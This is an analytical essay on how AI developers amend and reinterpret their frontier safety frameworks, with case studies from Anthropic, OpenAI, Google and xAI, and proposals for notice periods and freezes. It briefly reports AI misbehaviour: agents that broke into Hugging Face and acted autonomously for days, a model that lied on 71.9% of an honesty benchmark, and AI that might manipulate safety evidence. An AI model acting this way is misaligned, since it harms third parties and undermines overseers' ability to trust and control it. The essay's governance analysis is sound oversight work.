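Anthropic explained the choice between capabilities and productivity on its public log, but did not mention that it had changed the baseline and no longer compared progress with 2018 to 2024. In the policy's changelog, it said the substantive changes made the threshold "better reflect our underlying intent". Intent is relevant to whether a change is justified, but readers of version 3.0 could rely only on its wording.

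The situation that version 3.1 drops is also realistic. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI. That speedup would have brought the company closer to the threshold under version 3.0, but under version 3.1 it raises the pace Anthropic would expect without AI, and so moves the threshold further away. Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because hiring more people isn't automation. But outsiders could at least try to measure the old baseline, which was progress between 2018 and 2024. Only the company has the data to estimate well how fast progress would be without AI's help, which is the new baseline.

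The change also made the threshold stricter in ways that Anthropic could fairly have publicized. In its review of the February report, METR argued that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI could dramatically speed up research while people still chose its direction. The acceleration route covers that case, and the substitution route covers one in which a shortage of chips hides how capable the models have become. On balance, version 3.1 may well have been an improvement, but Anthropic should have put it through the procedure for a weakening and explained why the new baseline was better.

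### Anthropic's reasons for version 3.4

Anthropic explained version 3.4 more clearly. In the changelog, it said it had excluded steady or slowing progress because a slowdown elsewhere might keep offsetting the help from AI, so that the trend continued. In effect, it named a situation it had dropped and explained why, which is much of what a good classification requires.

That explanation covers only part of the change. It fits the chip shortage in the table, where the overall pace only matches the earlier record. It doesn't fit the case where progress would have slowed without AI, because the pace there rises from a peak of 1.3 to 2.2, a real acceleration that still falls short of the 2.6 that version 3.4 requires. Anthropic said its reasons concerned this scenario "particularly", so they may also have concerned others, but it did not say that the new wording would exclude a large overall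 speedup.

The threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but there are also other dangers. In the invented example, more than half of the progress comes from AI when chips are short. Anthropic warns elsewhere in the policy that when AI systems do much of the research behind a safety assessment, they may have manipulated the evidence. AI could come to do that much of a company's research while the company's overall pace stayed flat.

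Small differences in the definition soon mattered. The August Risk Report described Anthropic as of 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. According to Zinner, the report's public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Outsiders cannot tell whether the looser wording affected that judgement without knowing how the private figures compare with each baseline.

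Anthropic soon declared that it had met the threshold, even under the narrower definition. Zinner reports that it did so on 10 November in an amended stock-market filing, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Under version 3.0, the threshold depended on what "a model could" do, so Anthropic might have had to wait until it had such a model. The words "or expect", which it added in version 3.1, allowed it to declare the threshold met sooner.

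The determination also revealed a gap in the wording. The acceleration route depends on the company's rate of progress, but the review and delay duties apply to highly capable models. If Anthropic meets the threshold through expected progress, it's unclear whether it has such a model yet. The delay commitments also apply when it "will imminently develop" one, but the outside review duty applies only when a Risk Report covers one. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

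InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed initial training of its next frontier model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The report did not link the postponement to the RSP, so it is weak evidence that the delay commitments had any effect. The threshold may also change again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a report from TechCrunch, said the company was considering an update to the RSP to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

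### How nuclear plants classify changes

American nuclear plants have long had to separate changes they may make alone from those that need permission. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, an operator may change its plant or procedures without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only if the change doesn't alter the technical specifications in its licence and meets none of eight criteria. The operator must seek a licence amendment if the change would:

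- increase the frequency or consequences of an accident it has already analysed by more than a minimal amount (two criteria);
- do the same for the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety (two criteria);
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material; or
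- depart from the method of evaluation that the operator used in its safety analysis.

Meeting one criterion is enough to trigger the rule, so an operator that makes accidents more frequent cannot avoid it by making them less severe. A change that weakens a pause commitment in one respect and strengthens it in another should be treated the same way, at least until the developer has made its case.

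The criterion about methods is also worth copying. An operator may adjust its calculations if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious, but it cannot freely adopt a more favourable method to show that a change is safe. An equivalent rule for AI developers would count a new test as a weakening unless the developer shows that it triggers a pause at least as early as the old one, for instance by running both on the same models.

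The operator makes the initial classification itself, but it has to write down its reasons, keep the records, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. This works partly because the NRC can inspect those records and take action against the operator. Operators also start from a detailed safety analysis, so they can estimate whether an increase in risk is minimal. AI developers have much less to measure against, so "minimal" would give them too much discretion. A list of specific situations is cruder but easier for outsiders to check.

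### Who should classify a change

The person who proposes a change should write the comparison of the old and new rules but not have the final word on it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer both proposes updates and interprets the policy, so the same person can draft a new rule and decide what the old one required.

A better classifier would be someone who doesn't report to the proposer and has no financial stake in the next release. This could be an outside reviewer or a staff member who answers to an independent body such as the LTBT. Anthropic already has suitable rules for external reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone who works there, and their organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income.

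Whoever classifies a revision must also be free to publish their finding, because a developer with a veto could overrule them and stop them from warning anyone. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. It didn't use the veto, and METR aims to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

A change can be classified by example, without a vote. Anyone who thinks it is a weakening should name one situation in which the old text required a pause, safeguard or review and the new text doesn't. The change is then a weakening unless the developer can show that the old text never required that measure or that the new text still does. If the situation is unlikely, that could be a good reason to approve the change, but it doesn't make the change a clarification. Lawyers may separately have to decide whether the change is a "material modification"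 under the law, but their answer should not replace this classification.

If the disagreement continues, the stricter label should apply and the developer should publish both opinions. Staff and outsiders should be able to challenge a label after publication. If they find a situation that whoever classified the change missed, the developer should restore the old rule until it has completed the steps for a weakening. Otherwise, a developer would benefit from classifying changes carelessly, because even an obvious mistake would let it use the weaker rule until someone noticed.

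## Changes that leave the text alone

A developer can loosen a commitment without editing it, by applying the same words differently. Comparing versions of the text won't reveal this kind of reinterpretation, and the developer doesn't have to put it to its board or list it in a changelog.

The invented developer could continue training in March without changing the text of its rule. The rule allows training to continue only once the weights are secure against criminal groups. Staff could interpret "criminal groups" as groups with no help from inside the company, and decide that the existing security is good enough against those. They could decide that the model is mainly a coding assistant and that the biological threshold was never meant for such models. They could replace the biology test with a newer one that leaves the model below the threshold. Before the March test, they could also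 have postponed it until August, when the security work would be finished.

Every rule needs some interpretation, and a new test can be stricter than the one it replaces. In its 2024 self-review, Anthropic found that it had replaced one test and run another late, and neither seems to have done much harm. OpenAI has repeatedly made its hacking tests harder without editing its framework. Disputes tend to arise when a new interpretation lets a product go ahead.

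### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. According to the model's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

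Under the Preparedness Framework, a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale, because a model good at hacking could get around its developer's controls. OpenAI had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, so it could not stop harm in progress. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document meant to show that its protections work.

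OpenAI argued that it didn't need one. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is roughly the ability to carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

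In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks developers' policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI replied that the model had shown no long-range autonomy on proxy tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that if the rule really was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

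The framework gives OpenAI some support, because the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column that describes the risk. If the danger arises only when a model is also autonomous, the safeguard has little purpose for a model that isn't. OpenAI also lists a misalignment report as a potential response to long-range autonomy in any model rated High, which would be partly redundant if a High cybersecurity rating already required such a report.

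The critics' reading is better, though. The column that lists the required safeguards has no condition about autonomy. OpenAI also lists lack of autonomous ability among the claims it can make to show that a misaligned model would do no harm. That suggests OpenAI was meant to argue in a Safeguards Report that the model lacked this ability, with evidence and an estimate of the remaining risk. OpenAI instead gave the lack of ability as a reason it didn't need the report.

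OpenAI also treated two uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed the model had High hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out. But it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. That doesn't meet OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, but it isn't reassuring.

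The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that the models had apparently worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said this was clearly long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already rated High. If Johnston was right, any large-scale internal use of it would have required the safeguards under OpenAI's own reading.

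The break-in also raised the question of what Critical means. A model can reach that level in cybersecurity by two routes. The first requires exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston thought a plain reading of the threshold covered the July models, but he conceded that this phrase was disputable. The second route, novel attacks on hardened targets, has no such condition. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In September it called a different model, Astra, the first it had rated Critical, so it had evidently not given the July models that rating.

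Astra also raised a question about what "halt" means in OpenAI's promise for Critical models. In August, when OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical, it kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused, but not the training and evaluation that already met its new security requirements. OpenAI had treated "cannot rule out" as enough for a High rating in February, but in August it did not treat it as enough to stop all work on Astra.

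OpenAI wrote in February that it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. Ten months later, it had apparently not published a new version. Its practice has become stricter, and in November OpenAI reported that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. But the framework still contains a requirement with no condition about autonomy, and nothing in it refers to the note that added one.

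### Deep Think and the earlier evaluations

On 12 February 2026, a week after the Codex release, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard reasoning problems. According to the Midas Project's account, which Gallagher gives in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The version of Google's framework then in force, as Gallagher quotes it, called for evaluations when an update had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

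The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, Google added that its own further safety tests had shown the launch was safe. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later and gave it a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited the evaluations of the older one.

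The inference is plausible, but Gallagher supports it only with the timing. If true, Google's second answer weakens the charge, because the rule as quoted required Google to evaluate the update but did not clearly require it to publish the results at once. The second answer also makes the first harder to interpret. Google may have run the extra tests out of caution or because it thought the old ones were not enough, and outsiders had only the spokesperson's word as evidence.

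Even if Deep Think did run on Gemini 3 Pro, an old evaluation doesn't automatically cover a new mode. A model that can use more computing power on each answer may solve problems that it fails in its ordinary mode. The earlier tests are good evidence only if the testers gave the model similar resources. Google DeepMind says in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, that it seeks to do this so that its tests also reflect the systems likely to be built on a model. The company's first answer was reasonable if it did this for Gemini 3 Pro and was right about which model was running.

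In the same edition, Google sets two conditions for fully reassessing a later version of a model: the version must have meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google must believe that the gain could materially undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Outsiders can check the performance condition against public benchmarks but not what Google believes. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, found that many elements of the process already existed and that the new edition clarified when Google reassesses a model. The condition about belief may therefore describe how Google was already applying its rules in February.

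Google can also move a trigger without editing its framework. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google DeepMind judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant, it may update the threshold as part of its response. This is sensible when a test gives a warning too early. But the framework describes these thresholds only in general terms, so its text would not show the change.

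### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

xAI's rule contained a number, which makes this case simpler. Under its framework of August 2025, according to Gallagher, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, the benchmark it used for honesty under pressure. Within a week it had released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the limit did not cover a model built for coding.

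This argument has some merit, since people ask a coding model for programs more often than for statements of fact. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when the model acts on its own, as coding agents do. The timing is also hard to defend, because xAI could have written an exemption for coding models into the framework a week earlier, when it presumably knew it was about to release such a model.

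Gallagher describes this as ignoring a rule, which is fair if her account of the text is right. The numerical limit did not stop xAI from going ahead, but it limited how xAI could justify doing so. Because 71.9% is above 50%, xAI had to argue that the limit covered other models. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, for which Gallagher gives an honesty rate of 49%. She must mean dishonesty, because she describes the figure as just below the threshold.

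xAI had also let a deadline lapse, since by Gallagher's count its full framework came six months late. It didn't need to weaken its limits during those months, because its draft consisted largely of placeholders and had hardly set any.

### Who decides what a rule means

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP explicitly gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and receives staff reports of possible violations. To amend a clause, Anthropic must consult the LTBT, get the board's approval, and record the change publicly. The officer can reinterpret the clause without any of these steps, so making a promise harder to amend does not stop the developer from reinterpreting it instead.

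Anthropic has some checks on the officer. Staff can send a report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and if the report is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all such reports, whether or not Anthropic substantiated them, so an employee who thinks an interpretation of a clause is wrong can bring it to the board's attention. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedural commitments. The review excludes substantive outcomes, so the reviewer could confirm that the right person interpreted a clause without assessing whether the interpretation was correct.

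At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The Codex dispute was about what a safeguard rule required, and OpenAI announced its answer in the system card without saying who had decided. In all three disputes, the company that wanted to release the product also decided what its own rule meant.

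### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to settle how a threshold will be interpreted before anyone knows the test results. When a developer adopts a threshold, it would write down which models and modes the rule covers, which test counts and with what settings, and what score triggers the rule. xAI specified the score but apparently not the scope. If it had stated whether the rule covered coding models, readers could have objected before the release. Google could have said in advance how large a gain on a benchmark counts as material.

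Deciding in advance how a commitment will be interpreted makes it more rigid. Tests become outdated, as Anthropic found with its autonomy tasks, and nobody can foresee every kind of product. A developer will sometimes have good reason to depart from the interpretation it chose, and it should then treat the departure as a revision, giving the same notice and getting the same approval as it would for a change to the text.

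Some questions will still come up late. For these, the drafter can add a stricter-reading rule, under which the developer must follow the stricter of two reasonable readings of a clause until it amends the text. OpenAI's note would have triggered such a rule, because the company wrote that its wording could give the impression that the safeguards were required. OpenAI could then have put the safeguards in place, held off large-scale internal use, or amended the framework, which would have taken about one sentence. With a 30-day notice period, it would have had to publish the amendment by 6 January to use the looser reading on 5 February, when it published the system card.

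Under this rule, unclear wording counts against the developer, which gives it a reason to look for unclear clauses early. But a badly drafted sentence could cause weeks of delay for a harmless product or a useful one, such as a model that helps companies find and fix security flaws. Critics could also insist on a far-fetched meaning, so someone has to judge which meanings are reasonable. And a company that fears the rule may promise less in the first place.

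A public log of interpretations would help outsiders find the ones a developer has adopted. Each entry should give the date, the clause, the interpretation chosen and the one rejected, who decided, and which models it affects. It should state whether the developer already knew the relevant test results, since an interpretation adopted after a bad result deserves more suspicion. OpenAI's note contains several of these elements, and critics could challenge its interpretation because OpenAI had published it. But the note is in the safety report for one model, whereas the log should be published next to the framework.

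Staff make small interpretive decisions all the time, so the log should include only those that affect whether a pause, safeguard or review is required. Some entries would need redactions to protect security details or unreleased models. Lawyers may object, because an entry could later show that the company knew its reading was doubtful. If this risk led staff to discuss their doubts only in conversation, the log would omit them and be less useful than it looked.

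A developer could follow all these rules and still insist on a bad reading of its framework. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle disputes over interpretation before a model ships. She compares this with American accounting, where a nonprofit board overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards, so companies do not write the rules for their own audits. A smaller step would be to let developers keep writing their own frameworks but have a panel decide what they mean.

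Such a panel would need access to confidential test results and funding that didn't depend on pleasing the developer. It would also have to rule quickly. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on its Risk Reports within 30 days. At that pace, a ruling on Deep Think would have come about three weeks after Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stricter reading should apply while the panel decides, because otherwise the developer will gain from every delay. Even a fast panel can't fix a rule that requires nothing, and Gallagher makes a similar point about auditors.

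Anthropic has not adopted any of these remedies in full, and there is no sign that OpenAI has. The table shows the two companies' closest practices. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are a partial example of a reading fixed in advance, but it is unclear whether Google DeepMind or xAI has adopted any of the other remedies.

| Remedy | Closest practice at Anthropic | Closest practice at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
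| Reading fixed before results | None; Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about its evaluations | Sets scores in advance that suggest a model has reached a threshold, but also weighs other evidence |
| Stricter reading of unclear text | None for wording in general, but a Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if the RSO, CEO, board or LTBT judges that it is | None for wording, although it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High when the evidence was unclear |
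| Public log of interpretations | None; the changelog explains some readings once Anthropic has amended the text | Documents the advisory group's reasoning internally; employees can request a summary of its recommendations |
| Outside body that settles disputes | None; outside reviewers can publish criticism but cannot overrule the company | None; the advisory group may ask independent experts for their opinion |

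The change to the automated research threshold in version 3.4 of the RSP is the best example so far of how to handle an unclear rule. The Responsible Scaling Officer could have settled the question of steady or slowing progress with a judgement call that nobody outside Anthropic would have seen. Anthropic amended the text instead, so outsiders could read the weaker threshold and dispute it.

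## Publishing versions and giving advance notice

Amending a rule openly lets outsiders object, provided they can see exactly what changed and hear about it in time. Anthropic keeps a fuller public record of its revisions than OpenAI or Google DeepMind does. But it seems to have published every revision of the RSP on the day it took effect, so outsiders have had no advance notice.

### What a version record needs

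Each edition should have a number and three dates: when the board approved it, when the developer published it, and when it took effect. Anthropic's public page lists nine versions of the RSP by effective date only, so readers can't tell from the list whether a version was published before it took effect. Anthropic has also numbered the versions inconsistently. The cover of the October 2024 edition, now called version 2.0, has a date but no number. In the changelog, the company calls version 2.1 "RSP-2025", a name that could equally refer to version 2.2, which followed six weeks later.

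Developers should keep every past edition of their policies online. Anthropic links to all nine editions of its policy, although the policy commits it only to keeping the current one on its website. It does promise to keep past editions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap available, even though that document is less binding. Anthropic also archives former Roadmap goals. The entry for its goal on finding jailbreaks gives the original wording, the target date, and the dates when Anthropic set the goal, finished it and took it off the Roadmap. This archive is worth copying for retired commitments, with the reason for dropping each one added.

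Anthropic links a redline for version 2.2 and for versions 3.1 to 3.4, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 are the largest rewrites in the policy's history, and the public summary of version 2.1 did not mention that Anthropic had ended its promise to define the next safety level. Anyone with both files can make a redline in a few minutes, but most readers will rely on the summary.

Anthropic's summary for version 3.0 is very short. On both its public page and in the changelog, the company calls the version a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a blog post for the changes and the reasons for them. This barely meets its promise in version 2.2 to record any differences from the previous text in a changelog.

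A redline would not have helped much either, because almost every line of a rewrite is new. Readers needed a table that set each old commitment beside its replacement. Five entries from such a table might look like this, based on the texts that Anthropic published as versions 2.2 and 3.0:

| Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publish changes before they take effect | Publish them on or before the effective date | Weakening |
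| Run exercises for incidents, including a pause in training | No equivalent | Weakening |
| Aim to clarify unintended ambiguities in the next update | No equivalent | Weakening |
| Tell the board and the LTBT of a decision to proceed under ASL-3 safeguards before acting on it | Tell them promptly after approving a Risk Report, but get their approval if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks | Mixed |
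| Update the board regularly on substantial cases of noncompliance | Update it every quarter on all reports of possible noncompliance | Strengthening |

Anthropic's changelog lists none of these. The exercises matter most for a pause commitment, since a company that has never rehearsed a pause is more likely to find one impractical. Anthropic may still run them, but the policy no longer requires it to. The last entry shows that Anthropic would also have received credit for more improvements if it had published a full table.

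A changelog should give a reason for each change and label every weakening as one. Anthropic usually gives reasons, but it describes the size of a change in its own terms, such as "minor" or "clarificatory". It also keeps more than one log, and they don't always match, as with version 3.1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report, which is useful because it is cumulative. Someone who last read the policy in February wants to know the combined effect of four revisions, so a developer that revises this often should publish a redline against the last major version as well as the last minor one.

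OpenAI dates each edition of its framework and included a changelog in the 2025 edition, though the changelog left out a change about fine-tuning. Google DeepMind numbers and dates its editions and describes the main changes in announcements. Neither company is known to publish redlined versions showing what changed, and it is unclear what records Meta and xAI keep.

All these records are on the developers' own websites, where the developers can alter or remove them, so outsiders need independent copies with reliable dates. The developer can deposit each edition with a web archive on the day of publication. It can also send an outside body a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if even one character is altered, so that people can later confirm that a copy is genuine. Anthropic does not appear to have rewritten its log. The descriptions of versions 2.0 to 3.3 on its page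 in May 2026 were unchanged in November, though only someone who had kept a copy from May could check this.

Outside databases are useful only while somebody maintains them. AGORA's entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* lists an enactment date of 15 October 2024, and its summary still includes the ASL-3 requirement for autonomous R&D that Anthropic dropped in version 3.0.

### How the publication rule changed

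In version 1.0, Anthropic promised that updates would appear in the document "before they are implemented". In version 2.0, as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy*, it promised to update the public version "before any changes take effect". Version 2.2 has the same sentence. In version 3.0, Anthropic changed this to a promise to share the new text "prior to or on its effective date", and that wording remains in version 3.4.

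The February 2026 rewrite therefore weakened the rule slightly. Anthropic previously had to publish a change before applying it, but it can now apply a looser rule first, as long as it publishes the rule the same day.

In practice, little changed. Anthropic announced version 2.0 on 15 October 2024, the day it took effect, and its post explaining version 3.0 is also dated the day that version took effect. All the other entries in the public log match the effective dates too. The old rule would have allowed same-day publication if Anthropic published a few hours before it acted. The new wording probably just describes what Anthropic was already doing. Still, Anthropic loosened part of the revision procedure, which ought to be among the hardest parts of a framework to change, and did not list the edit.

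Anthropic gives its customers much more warning. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reported that the company updated its usage policy on a Thursday in October 2026, for the first time in more than a year. The new rules included a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards its models. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI* (2026) quoted the company as saying the policy would take effect on 12 November. If the Thursday was 8 October, users had 35 days' notice.

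The difference exists because customers have to change their behaviour to comply with a usage policy, whereas only Anthropic has to comply with the RSP. But people outside the company bear much of the risk when it loosens the RSP, so they need time to object, just as customers need time to adapt.

### Thirty days' notice for version 2.2

A notice period delays a developer only if the developer needs the new rule before the period ends. If the notice lasts *n* days and the developer needs the change in *t* days, the delay is *n* − *t* days, or zero if *t* is larger. Version 2.2 of the RSP, which narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard must protect against, took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, so *t* was 8. With 30 days' notice from 14 May, the change would have taken effect on 13 June, 22 days after the launch.

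| Notice | Effective date if published on 14 May | Gap after the launch | Latest publication date for no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21 May | None | 15 May |
| 14 days | 28 May | 6 days | 8 May |
| 30 days | 13 June | 22 days | 22 April |
| 60 days | 13 July | 52 days | 23 March |

During those 22 days, Anthropic would have had to follow version 2.1. It could have launched on schedule if its security already met the old standard. Otherwise, it could have reduced the number of employees who had or could request access to the weights until the remaining risk from insiders was small enough. It could also have used the interim measures that its policy allowed, such as storing the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network. Such a network would probably suit a model in testing better than one serving customers from many machines.

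Postponing the launch would not have been enough, because the security standard covers the storage of weights and the weights of Opus 4 already existed. If no interim measure had worked, the policy would have required Anthropic to delete them, an absurd response to a 22-day gap. A drafter who adds a notice period should therefore include a rule that lets the developer keep the model in isolated storage, unused, until the new text takes effect.

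Anthropic could also have published the change earlier. If it had included the new footnote in version 2.1, on 31 March, a 30-day notice period would have ended on 30 April, about three weeks before the launch. Nobody outside the company knows whether it had seen the need for the change by 31 March. A notice period gives staff a reason to look for such problems early, because those found late are more likely to delay a launch.

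### Asking for comments

Notice alone only makes the developer wait. In a comment period, it also invites objections and answers them before deciding on the final text.

Version 3.0 is good evidence that comments on drafts would help. Readers pointed out the ambiguity in its R&D threshold after the release, and the text stayed in force for 37 days before Anthropic corrected it. With a 30-day comment period, they might have found the problem before the release.

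A notice period of 30 days seems long enough, since Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a whole Risk Report, and a revised framework is usually much shorter. A developer could accept comments for the first 20 days and spend the last 10 publishing its replies and making corrections. If a correction weakens the draft further, that change needs a new notice period. Otherwise a developer could publish a draft with only minor changes and add the change it really wanted on the last day.

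The four revisions that followed version 3.0 show how a 30-day rule would work for a company that revises often. Version 3.2 gave the LTBT more power over outside reviews, so it could have taken effect immediately. Versions 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4 each loosened something, and would have taken effect on 2 May, 25 June and 7 August. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that it urgently needed any of them sooner. For example, the new rule on which employees receive the unredacted Risk Report would have taken effect a week before the August report came out.

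Anthropic published that report on 14 August but assessed risks as of 15 July. With 30 days' notice, the looser R&D threshold in version 3.4 would have applied on 14 August but not on 15 July. The framework should state which version governs in such cases. The version in force on the date as of which risks are assessed is the better choice, because otherwise a developer could get an easier test by delaying publication.

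### Freezes

A notice period delays a weaker rule but doesn't prevent it from applying to the model that prompted the change. In the invented example, the developer finds in March that its model has reached the biological threshold and publishes a higher threshold the same day. Thirty days later, it resumes training with the security work unfinished. Under a freeze, the developer could still raise the threshold for future models, but the current model would stay under the old one.

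A freeze would have been useful at OpenAI in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company planned to rewrite its framework, and fourteen days later OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Nothing in the framework prevented OpenAI from moving the threshold for Astra's benefit during those two weeks, though it did not do so.

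A freeze can start when a model reaches a threshold or at a fixed time before a release, such as 30 days. Starting it at the threshold is simple, but a developer that expects a bad result can edit the rule the week before the test. Starting it before a release prevents that edit. But if the freeze applies to the whole framework, a company that releases something every few weeks could never loosen anything, because it would always be within 30 days of a release.

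The drafter can avoid both problems by applying the freeze to each model separately. A model would stay under the edition in force when its main training run began, plus any stricter rules adopted later. The developer could then revise the framework at any time, but no weakening would apply to a model already in training. The framework would need to define "new model" carefully, because the developer could otherwise restart a run under another name to get the newer rules. It could, for example, treat any model that builds on an existing model's weights as the same model.

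The drawback is that a mistaken rule keeps applying to the models it already covers. If the hypothetical developer's threshold was too low, its model would be held up until August for no benefit. A freeze therefore needs an exception for false alarms, and Anthropic wrote one in 2023.

### False alarms, emergencies and stricter rules

Under version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic could resume training after a false alarm only if the test had been more cautious than the intended sixfold margin and the company confirmed that the model was neither at the next level of risk nor close to it. Anthropic also had to write new tests and update the policy through the normal process, with the board's approval, before it resumed training.

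The order of these steps was valuable because Anthropic kept training paused while it changed the rule, so the company could not resume first and revise the text afterwards. The rule no longer had a purpose after Anthropic removed the tests from the policy in version 2.0.

One weakness was that Anthropic judged for itself whether the alarm was false. Another was that its chips sat idle while it deliberated, which put pressure on everyone involved to finish quickly. A full notice period would reduce the rush, but every false alarm would then cause a month's delay, which may lead developers to design tests that rarely raise an alarm. A reasonable compromise is to require that an outsider confirm the alarm was false, and that the developer publish the new test with the evidence and then wait a week.

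Version 1.0 treated tightening the policy differently, requiring protective action before any change to the text. If a model had already passed the next level during training, Anthropic would update the policy only after locking down the weights and completing a detailed post-mortem. If staff discovered they had underestimated a model already on sale, the company would stop supplying it to new customers, check existing uses for serious risks, and then change the policy to prevent a repeat.

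A drafter should keep this asymmetry and let the developer tighten a rule immediately. But undoing a stricter rule counts as a weakening, so a developer that tightens a rule in a hurry may have to give 30 days' notice to go back, which could discourage quick action. The drafter can address this by letting the developer set an expiry date when it adopts the stricter rule. For instance, the developer might promise to keep a model offline for three weeks, and the restriction would then end without a revision.

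The extreme-emergency clause in version 1.0, which gave the example of a reckless rogue state, allowed the developer to loosen its restrictions only if AI would be helpful in the defence. A dangerous rival was therefore not sufficient grounds for loosening them unless a more capable model would help to stop it.

Anthropic set no deadline for publishing its reasons and no date for the normal rules to return. A drafter who copies the clause should add both. For example, the developer could have to publish its reasons within seven days, and the exception could lapse after 30 days unless the developer publicly renewed it. The revision clause in version 3.4 has no emergency exception, and Anthropic hardly needs one because the clause imposes no waiting period.

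### What the delay costs

Thirty days is a long time in the AI industry. Google released its updated Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro a week apart in February 2026, and a competitor that waited a month would have missed both. OpenAI acknowledged in November that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Delays also hurt customers, particularly if the delayed model would have helped them find and fix security flaws.

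Anthropic has since chosen a longer delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that the company's postponed training run will start at least six weeks late. Amodei called this substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

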